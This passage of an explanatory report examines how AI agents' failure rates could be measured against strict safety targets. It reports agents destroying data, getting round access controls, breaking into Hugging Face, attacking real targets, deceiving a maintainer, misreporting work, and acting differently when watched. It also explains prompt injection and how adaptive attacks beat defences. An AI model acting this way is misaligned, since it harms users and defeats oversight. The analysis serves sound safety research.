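On METR's curve, the failure rate falls to one in a million at a task length of 0.06 seconds. No task is that short, and METR has no data near that part of the curve. Very rare failures may also have causes unrelated to task length, such as a wrong entry in an inventory.

Time horizons also count failures to complete a task, which are different from doing damage. An agent that gives up after an hour has failed even if it harmed nobody, while one that fixes a program but deletes somebody's files along the way could still pass if the test checks only the program. METR's figures can help people judge how much work will be handed to agents, and so how much exposure to expect, but they don't measure how dangerous that work will be.

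### Damage reported by users of coding agents

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) studies harm that arises during ordinary use, without an attacker. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 reports about 13 AI models and coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report problems. Three language models voted on which reports described safety failures, which left 789. Three people then read those, discarded feature requests and ordinary bugs, and confirmed 547 incidents.

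The most common types were these. One incident could belong to several.

| What the agent did | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Got round an access control | 100 | 18.3% |
| Claimed to have done something without evidence of doing it | 86 | 15.7% |

The readers rated each incident's severity from 1 to 5. They put 176 at level 4 (high) and 150 at level 5 (critical), together about 60% of the total. Users lost data in 170 incidents. The "critical" level can include modest financial losses. In one of the examples used to define it, a developer asked Claude Code to set up a cloud database for 35 megabytes of data. The agent chose an enterprise product at $375 a month, and the developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400.

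Bug fixing and system configuration accounted for more than 65% of the incidents. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that the risk of catastrophe grows with an agent's freedom to change things. That is plausible, but their data can't establish it. They collected only failures, so, as they acknowledge, they can't calculate the probability of failure per task. If developers mostly use agents to fix bugs, most incidents will involve bug fixing even if it is no riskier than writing documentation.

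Calculating how often the agents did serious damage requires knowing how many tasks they did in total, and that number is missing. The 547 incidents are 3.3% of the 16,586 reports, but the reports cover only complaints. If the agents had performed a million tasks, the 326 high or critical incidents would mean one in about 3,000 tasks. With a billion tasks, the rate would be about one in 3 million. If users reported only one serious incident in 100, the true rate would be 100 times higher in either case. Aviation can express accidents as a rate because airlines record their flight hours. AI companies could make a similar calculation possible for the agents they host by publishing the number of actions alongside the number of incidents.

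### PocketOS and Hugging Face

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding tool called Cursor. It used an access token that allowed it to delete storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider. According to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also destroyed the backups, which were stored in the same place. The newest separate copy was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, which PocketOS could not have done alone.

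Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar, earlier incident from 2025, in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. In both cases the agent had the access it needed to destroy the data, and nothing outside the model stopped it.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was different, because the agents had no authorised access to the company they harmed. OpenAI was running a cyber-security evaluation and had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. A break-in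 is harder to reverse than a deletion, because the victim can rebuild its servers and replace its passwords but can't make information secret again once an intruder has read it.

The breach also shows that even a count of failures can be ambiguous. An insurer might record one incident, while someone estimating the chance that an agent would join in might note that 700 of the 1,200 agents, or 58%, took part. Neither figure measures the risk from a single agent working alone, since the agents influenced one another.

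### Tests of harmful actions that nobody requested

Later that month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a similar incident in one of its own evaluations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, an agent also acted against real people or organisations on the internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving the change. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

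Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Both of Sol's actions came from one run, so the rates per run were:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an action against real targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

These rates are less precise than they look. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), researchers traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours. One agent also left public messages that agents in later runs found and used, so the runs were not independent.

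The conditions were unlike a normal deployment. AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and actions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could succeed only by going beyond its task. OpenAI points out in its own account that nobody had told the agents what they were and were not allowed to do on the internet. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the behaviour entirely unsurprising in such a setting.

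The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in some runs with correct instructions. A hospital wouldn't ask its agent to hack anything, but it would give the agent real credentials and probably some internet access. AISI doesn't claim to know how likely such behaviour is in other settings. In a separate analysis of its cyber tests, AISI found that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted a forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut. The models did not reliably admit to this, so asking agents afterwards would not settle how common such behaviour is.

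In September, AISI published results from simulations in which the agent could not reach any real target. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, again with the cyber classifiers off. Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The Next Web reported both figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

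OpenAI's own test ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI found Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, explains that OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face breach to see what a model does when its task is difficult or impossible. Sol was tested without its production safeguards.

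Several things could explain why the tests disagree. Astra may have learned to stay within bounds in situations like those in OpenAI's test but not in those like AISI's, or it may have recognised one of the situations as a test. Part of the gap in AISI's results could also reflect skill, since the figures count completed attacks and a more capable model completes more of what it tries. A buyer who saw only one of the tests would draw the wrong conclusion about at least one setting. Sol misbehaved at a rate of 3%, 6% or 48% depending on the test, so none of these figures can be treated as its general rate.

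OpenAI has also run a much larger test on ordinary work, a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour. Socket reports 34 flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks (about one in 1,600) and 73 for Sol (about one in 740).

This test is closer to the hospital's situation, because nobody designed the tasks to tempt the agent. But agents may rarely have met the kind of difficulty that led to the incidents at Hugging Face and AISI. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, rejects general claims about a model's alignment that rest on flags from mundane tasks. OpenAI itself cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Still,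 the simulation has a known number of tasks, which the GitHub reports lack.

### How far these rates are from one in a million

All the measured rates are well above one in a million.

| Test | Rate per run or task | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| AISI simulation, GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | 292,000 |
| AISI incident, Mythos 5 | 21% | 209,000 |
| AISI simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 63,000 |
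| OpenAI coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.13% | 1,350 |
| OpenAI coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra | 0.063% | 630 |

The first three rows differ from the last two largely because the agents were working in different situations. A hospital would need to know how often its own agent will meet a task that it can't complete by permitted means. If that happened on one task in 10,000, and the agent then overstepped its authority 20% of the time, the overall rate would be one in 50,000 tasks. The hospital might see nothing wrong for months, even though its agent oversteps its authority one time in five when it gets stuck.

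The table also compares unlike things. Its rates are per task, while the hospital's limit is per action, and a task can take many actions. If each of OpenAI's coding tasks took 50 actions (an invented figure), Astra's flags would amount to

$$\frac{34}{54{,}218 \times 50} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-5}$$

per action, or one in 80,000. Most flagged actions would presumably not have caused a catastrophe. On the other hand, a search for misaligned behaviour could miss honest errors.

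The following estimates ignore missed errors and assume that the hospital agent would be flagged at the same rate. If about one flag in 13 marked a catastrophic action, the agent's risk of catastrophe would be one in a million per action. To meet the limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, no more than one flag in about 90,000 could mark a catastrophic action. The 34 flags are too few to show which proportion is closer to the truth.

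## Can testing show that an agent is safe enough?

The hospital could test its agent in a trial and see whether a catastrophe occurs. If none does, how much the hospital has learned depends on how long the trial lasted. To show a rate of no more than one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the trial would have to last about 30,000 years. Aircraft software engineers faced the same problem more than thirty years ago. Researchers have since found ways to estimate the probability of some rare language model outputs without waiting for them to occur, but those outputs are much simpler events than a hospital outage.

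### The rule of three

As before, an agent that fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of completing $n$ trials without a failure. If $p$ is high, a long clean run takes a lot of luck, so statisticians commonly reject any value of $p$ that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

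The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, uses the exact formula to calculate that an agent with 20 clean trials could still have a failure rate of 13.9%, and one with 50 clean trials a rate of 5.8%.

A single failure considerably increases the number of trials needed. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), it takes 45 trials without a failure to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and 77 trials if one fails.

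The hospital agent's limit is about 1.4 catastrophic actions in 10 billion, so it would need about 22 billion actions without a catastrophe to show that it meets the limit. At 730,000 actions a year, that takes 30,000 years. However busy the agent is, a trial in normal service must last three times as long as the tolerable interval between catastrophes. One year without a catastrophe therefore shows only that the agent probably causes no more than three a year.

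An acceptable agent could also fail the trial. An agent that exactly met the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing 22 billion actions without a catastrophe, and one that was ten times safer would have about a 74% chance.

For less demanding targets, the rule gives a feasible number of test runs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, proposes that an agent's probability of damaging existing services should be about one in 100,000, and reports that no current system is close to this. Demonstrating that a system had met this target would take 300,000 runs without such damage.

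### Why more testing doesn't solve the problem

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure every 10 billion hours. They calculated that testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would wait 114 years, and one failure is still far too few for a good estimate.

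The problem is milder for driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) started from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

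But a test can run faster than real life. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system makes one decision a day and a tester can check each decision in a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 1.32 years. They didn't expect this to help much with flight computers, which make ten or more decisions a second. Faster testing suits AI agents better because a company can run thousands of copies at once. If only ten of the hospital agent's daily actions could cause the catastrophe, the hospital would need to test about 110 million such actions without a failure. If each took a minute, 1,000 simulated copies could finish in 11 weeks.

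The hospital would need 110 million different, realistic situations and a way to tell whether each decision would have caused a catastrophe. For agents, these requirements are a bigger obstacle than computing power. If the simulation's builders overlooked a way to disable a hospital, the simulation would never count it, no matter how many decisions the agent made.

Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten testing enough either. In one of six programs whose test data Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% between the first bug fix and the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

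Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so those that remain are harder to find and less rewarding to fix. They cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. In their own example, a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average at that point.

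Engineers might instead combine several imperfect systems. If three programs vote, and each fails independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested whether failures are independent, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too.

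Testers also cannot easily confirm that two systems fail independently. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, joint failures are 1,000 times as frequent as calculated, yet a 100-year test would most likely show none. A hospital that uses a second language model to check the first has the same problem, and it is probably worse if both models were trained on much the same text.

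According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level, even though it recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini report that Britain's nuclear regulator had stricter guidelines, which never allowed anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate safeguards.

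That approach would make the hospital's target feasible to test. Suppose again that only ten daily actions are dangerous, and that an independent safeguard stops 999 out of 1,000 catastrophic ones. The agent could then get one in 36,500 dangerous actions catastrophically wrong and still meet the target. Demonstrating that rate would take about 110,000 trials without a failure, and demonstrating the safeguard's failure rate would take about 3,000 more. The hospital would still have to justify assuming that the agent and the safeguard fail independently, and would probably do better to examine how the safeguard works than to wait for joint failures.

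### What evidence from before the trial can add

The rule of three ignores everything the hospital knew before the trial. Bayesian statistics takes that knowledge into account by starting with a degree of belief and updating it as results come in. For somebody who starts with no knowledge at all, Littlewood and Strigini derive the chance that a system which has run for a time $t_0$ without failing will run for a further time $t$:

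$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After one clean year, the hospital agent would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year. The hospital would need 9,999 clean years to bring that chance down to one in 10,000. The rule of three gives a longer period, 30,000 years, because it sets a 95% upper bound on the risk instead of estimating the expected risk in the next year.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that complete ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, but they also show how strong the starting belief would have to be. In one of their examples, an engineer sees 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million more. To reach that conclusion, the engineer must have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test, so the test added only four percentage points.

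People find it hard to express a belief about every possible failure rate, and small changes in how they express it can alter the answer a lot. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support and assumes the worst about everything else.

In a simple version, $\theta$ is the hospital's confidence before the trial that the agent has no way of causing a catastrophe. If it does have one, let $u$ be its chance of getting through a year without causing a catastrophe. After $k$ clean years, the chance of a catastrophe in the next year is

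$$\frac{(1-\theta)\,u^k\,(1-u)}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,u^k}$$

Nobody knows $u$, so the hospital uses the value that gives the highest answer. A severe flaw would probably have appeared during the trial, and a very mild one is unlikely to strike next year. For a long trial, the worst case is a flaw that strikes about once in $k$ years.

| Confidence before the trial | Worst-case risk in the year after one clean year | Clean years needed to reach 1 in 10,000 |
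|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6% | About 390 |
| 99% | 0.25% | About 37 |
| 99.9% | 0.025% | About 3 |

Prior evidence can therefore save the hospital thousands of years of testing, and one possible source is the supplier's record. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a development method that has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$ has a $(n+1)/(n+2)$ chance of succeeding again. Nine successful versions of a model would justify 91% confidence in the tenth, and it would take 98 to justify 99%. But a version counts as a success only if it met the hospital's limit, and nobody has established that for any model. A restriction that stops the agent from reaching the backups at all would be a better reason for confidence, because an engineer can inspect it.

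### Estimating failures too rare to observe

For about two years, researchers have been trying to estimate how often a language model does something it rarely does, without waiting for it to happen. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied very small models with one to four layers. They fed in random text of a given kind, such as Spanish words or fragments of code, and estimated the chance that the model would output a particular token next. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, by running the models on about 4.3 billion inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs.

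Their most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws the test inputs from a distribution $q$ that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for having done so. If $p(x)$ is the real probability of input $x$ and $q(x)$ its probability in the test,

$$\Pr(\text{rare output}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \cdot \mathbf{1}(x \text{ produces it})\right]$$

Suppose a model always fails when a certain word appears, never fails otherwise, and the word appears in one input in a million. A tester can put the word in half the test inputs and correct for this by counting each failure as two millionths of a failure. Half the tests fail, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million, which is correct.

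On the four-layer model, the best method's errors imply that a typical estimate was wrong by a factor of about five. Always guessing the same number would have been wrong by a factor of about 14. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Wu and Hilton adjusted its raw estimates with a formula they had fitted to the true probabilities.

Importance sampling depends on finding some inputs that trigger the failure. Wu and Hilton describe an extreme case in which a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which makes it practically impossible to find an input that produces a chosen output. A tester who finds no such input will estimate the probability of failure as zero, which could be badly wrong.

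They therefore tried a method that needs no examples of the failure. It records the numbers inside the network just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and combines parts from different runs. About 65,000 runs give 4.3 billion combinations, and the method counts how many would produce the rare token. It works only if the two parts vary independently. On the four-layer model, its estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about nine, and it remained less accurate than importance sampling even with more runs.

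*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tests a method called multilevel splitting on the same small models. The method breaks one very unlikely event into a series of more likely steps. If one in ten internal states gets partway towards the rare output, one in ten of those gets further, and so on for nine steps, the event has a probability of one in a billion. At each step, the program discards the states furthest from the rare output and makes altered copies of the rest.

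This method had less overall bias than the recombination method, which tended to overestimate, particularly for the rarest tokens. But the errors of this method varied more from token to token, and some of its estimates were far too low. Parulekar and Liu traced some of the low estimates to a poor fit between the real internal states and the distribution from which the program drew its altered copies. A hospital might prefer a method that usually errs on the high side, since a false alarm does less harm than an unexpected outage. Parulekar and Liu also point out that nobody testing a real product would have the true probabilities needed for Wu and Hilton's adjustment.

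*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to complete answers. The method alters a model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that readily gives harmful answers, samples from that version, and reweights the results to match the original. It can estimate a harmful-answer probability of about one in 10,000 with 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would take 10,000 on average to produce one harmful answer. But the estimate is for one fixed request, so a hospital would still need to know which requests its agent will receive. The estimate could also be too low if the original model can give kinds of harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely gives.

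Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the most dangerous requests found in a test. They first estimate each request's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

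$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

Here $1/n$ is the share of requests that score at least $\psi$, and $a$ and $b$ are the fitted constants. Extending the line gives the worst score to expect among a much larger number of requests.

For example, suppose the worst request in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on this model it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in requests. The worst request in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A behaviour that testers would almost certainly never see could therefore become fairly likely to occur for some user once enough people use the product.

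Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 generations. When they forecast the worst request, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. They also forecast power-seeking choices in multiple-choice questions, with smaller errors, but caution that such answers may not reflect how a model behaves in more open-ended situations.

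Their method assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that the ten highest scores follow the pattern of the extreme tail. They checked it on deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but if the hospital tested its agent in a million situations, it would have to extrapolate by a factor of about 7,000 to reach its limit of one in 7 billion. The hospital would also have to run each situation many times to measure a small elicitation probability, and a catastrophe may take a long series of actions to unfold.

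*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead puts an upper bound on the probability of failures unlike those that testers have already seen. The bound treats all failures alike, however harmful they are, and the paper acknowledges that it can't deal with an unobserved failure that is improbable but very harmful, such as the hospital's catastrophe.

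### The conditions behind every estimate

Whichever method the hospital uses, the result applies to the agent in use only if the test inputs resemble real ones, the model stays the same, the trials are independent, and the agent behaves as it would outside a test. All four conditions can fail for agents, and a record of the agent's real work can partly make up for this.

Littlewood and Strigini observe that nobody knows how to convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another. This problem is worse for agents because they are sensitive to details such as the wording of a request, and an attacker may choose those details. The hospital could collect realistic inputs by running the agent alongside its administrators for a year, with the agent proposing actions and the staff deciding what to do. But the agent would never deal with the consequences of its own mistakes,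 so the later steps of a task would be less realistic than the first. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing their forecasts during live use, which would at least show when the inputs were becoming more dangerous.

A change of model is harder to deal with. If the supplier releases a new version every month and the hospital treats each as a new product, it never has more than a month of evidence. A month without a catastrophe rules out only rates above 36 a year. The previous version's record is probably some evidence about its successor, but Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. They also warn that a bad fix could increase the failure rate by any amount. The hospital could insist on staying with one version, but it would then have to accept that version's known faults. It would also have to keep the agent's instructions and tools the same.

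Repeated runs of the same task are not independent. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that an inexpensive model succeeded in 29.6% of its attempts at airline customer-service tasks. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the model would have succeeded five times out of five on only about 0.2% of tasks, but it did so on 8%, because some tasks were much easier for it than others. If the hospital ran 1,000 tasks 100 times each, the 100,000 results would, in the worst case, provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 0.3%, compared with 0.003% for 100,000 independent trials.

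Operating data can help here if it comes from many hospitals with different equipment and staff. A thousand hospitals would accumulate 30,000 years of experience in 30 years. That experience still wouldn't be fully independent, because some events affect every hospital at once. If a flaw appears only when a major software supplier changes the format of its security notices, and that happens once in ten years, all thousand hospitals could go a year without a failure and then fail in the same week.

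The hardest condition to check is that the agent behaves the same way in testing as in use. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. They suggest estimating the probability of a catastrophe across a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might encounter in use, even if each real situation has only a tiny probability within that range. Their current methods can't do this for an agent because they handle only single tokens and inputs made of independently chosen words.

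Records of real work avoid the problem of an agent recognising artificial tests, but they don't show what it would do with an opportunity it hasn't yet had. If the hospital agent spends a blameless year without access to the backups, its record contains no decisions about whether to delete them.

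## Does a failure rate mean anything when an attacker chooses the inputs?

Even a perfectly measured failure rate for the hospital agent would be an average over the tickets, logs and security notices that ordinary work produces. An attacker doesn't wait for ordinary work to produce a dangerous one. Let $A$ be the set of texts that an outsider could get in front of the agent, and $p(x)$ the chance that the agent does something catastrophic after reading text $x$. An attacker who searches well enough can push the chance of catastrophe towards

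$$\max_{x \in A} p(x)$$

The average failure rate puts almost no limit on the highest failure rate an attacker can get by choosing the input. If a text $x$ makes up a share $D(x)$ of the agent's normal inputs and the average failure rate is $p$, then the failure rate on that text, $p(x)$, can't exceed $p/D(x)$. This limits $p(x)$ for a message that arrives every day, but for a message that nobody has ever sent, $D(x)$ is zero and $p(x)$ could be 100%.

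Suppose the agent opens the firewall to everyone whenever an input contains a certain phrase, and never fails otherwise. If the phrase appears by chance in one of every 10 billion ordinary inputs, the agent meets the hospital's limit of 1.4 catastrophic actions in 10 billion. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can get in with one support ticket, and can then use it on every other hospital that bought the same agent.

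### From one attempt to a hundred

Attackers rarely find the worst input at once, so the number of attempts matters. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

After ten attempts it is about 10%, and after 500 it is over 99%.

Real attack attempts are not independent. The security-testing company Gray Swan measured how often very strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been 38% and 99%.

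The most likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) contains an extreme case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. It succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of those successes came from a single scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time. If they had been spread at random, roughly nine of the 14 scenarios would have had at least one. The 0.54% average doesn't describe that scenario or the other 13, where every attempt failed, and a hospital can't tell in advance which kind of scenario its own system resembles.

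### Why a model can take data for instructions

Most of these figures concern prompt injection. Outsiders could plant instructions for the hospital agent in much of what it reads, including suppliers' security notices and emails that staff forward to the help desk.

In the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that this weakness may be permanent. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, somebody types part of a command into a box meant for a surname, for example, and a badly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. In the 2010s, attackers used SQL injection to steal data from Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection'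 attacks might never go away*.

Programmers have a complete remedy for SQL injection, the parameterised query. The website sends the command and the user's input separately, and the database never treats the input as part of a command. A language model has no equivalent. It receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and it only predicts the next token. Developers can mark which part is data, train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, or scan for suspicious text. David C objects that all of these try to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't contain one.

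In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker could do the worst that the agent's tools allow. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

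The argument gives good reason to doubt that prompt injection can be ruled out, but it doesn't show how often injections will succeed. People also lack a built-in boundary between data and instructions, which is why phishing works, yet some people are much harder to fool than others. Training could make successful injections very rare without ever making them impossible. The NCSC says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

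### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to each defence. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the model's rules.

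Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and most had rates above 90% against the adaptive attackers. The results were similar for very different kinds of defence:

- Two methods that change the wording around untrusted text let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list, but over 95% of adaptive ones.
- A model trained to resist injections went from 2% to 96%.
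- Three of the four separate detectors, which scan text for attacks, failed more than 90% of the time. The fourth did best of all the defences and still failed 71% of the time.
- A defence that runs the model a second time on a hidden dummy task failed 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about it, and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

The group also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Together, the contestants broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69% of them. Passing an automated test is therefore weak evidence that a system will withstand human attackers.

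Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, and left open how much effort that would take. They deliberately gave the attackers a lot of computing power, and in the tests on detectors the attacker could see the detector's confidence score, so the results don't show that a typical attacker would succeed nine times out of ten. They also caution that the rates for different defences aren't comparable, because the tests differed. The study does undermine any claim of safety that rests on a fixed list of attacks. Many of the defences had in effect been fitted to known attacks, and the defences with the best published scores were often among the easiest to break with new ones.

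### Attack success rates in 2026

The largest public test of current agents is a contest that Gray Swan held with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to cause a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even 0.5% would matter to anyone facing hundreds of attempts.

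Contestants had some advantages over real attackers. They could read the agent's whole conversation beforehand, and they knew which action they had to trigger. But they could add only one message to each conversation, and an intruder who didn't care about being noticed would have had an easier task.

The number of successful attacks also overstates the number of different weaknesses found. Dziemian and colleagues removed attacks with identical text, but not reworded copies. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research that found that a large set of attacks can be mostly one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

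Gray Swan has turned attacks from its contests into a benchmark, which several developers now use. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds.

| Published | Attacks used | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 1,130 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| July 2026 | 1,130 | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| July 2026 | 1,130 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| September 2026 | 1,810 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
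| September 2026 | 1,810 | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| December 2026 | Not stated | Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| December 2026 | Not stated | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

Anthropic published the July figures, and OpenAI published the September ones. The December figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an independent public record that keeps its test items private so they stay out of models' training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported the December figures.

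Some new models have proved much harder to breach than their predecessors when a single tester used the same attacks on both. Opus 5 was breached less than half as often as Opus 4.8, and Astra less than a third as often as Sol. But Sol barely improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which Anthropic measured at 20.8% with the July attacks. The lowest rate in the table has stayed at about 2% since July, and Nvidia's open Nemotron model is almost certain to fail. Sol's rate also differed by seven points between two tests two months apart, probably mainly because the second test included newer attacks.

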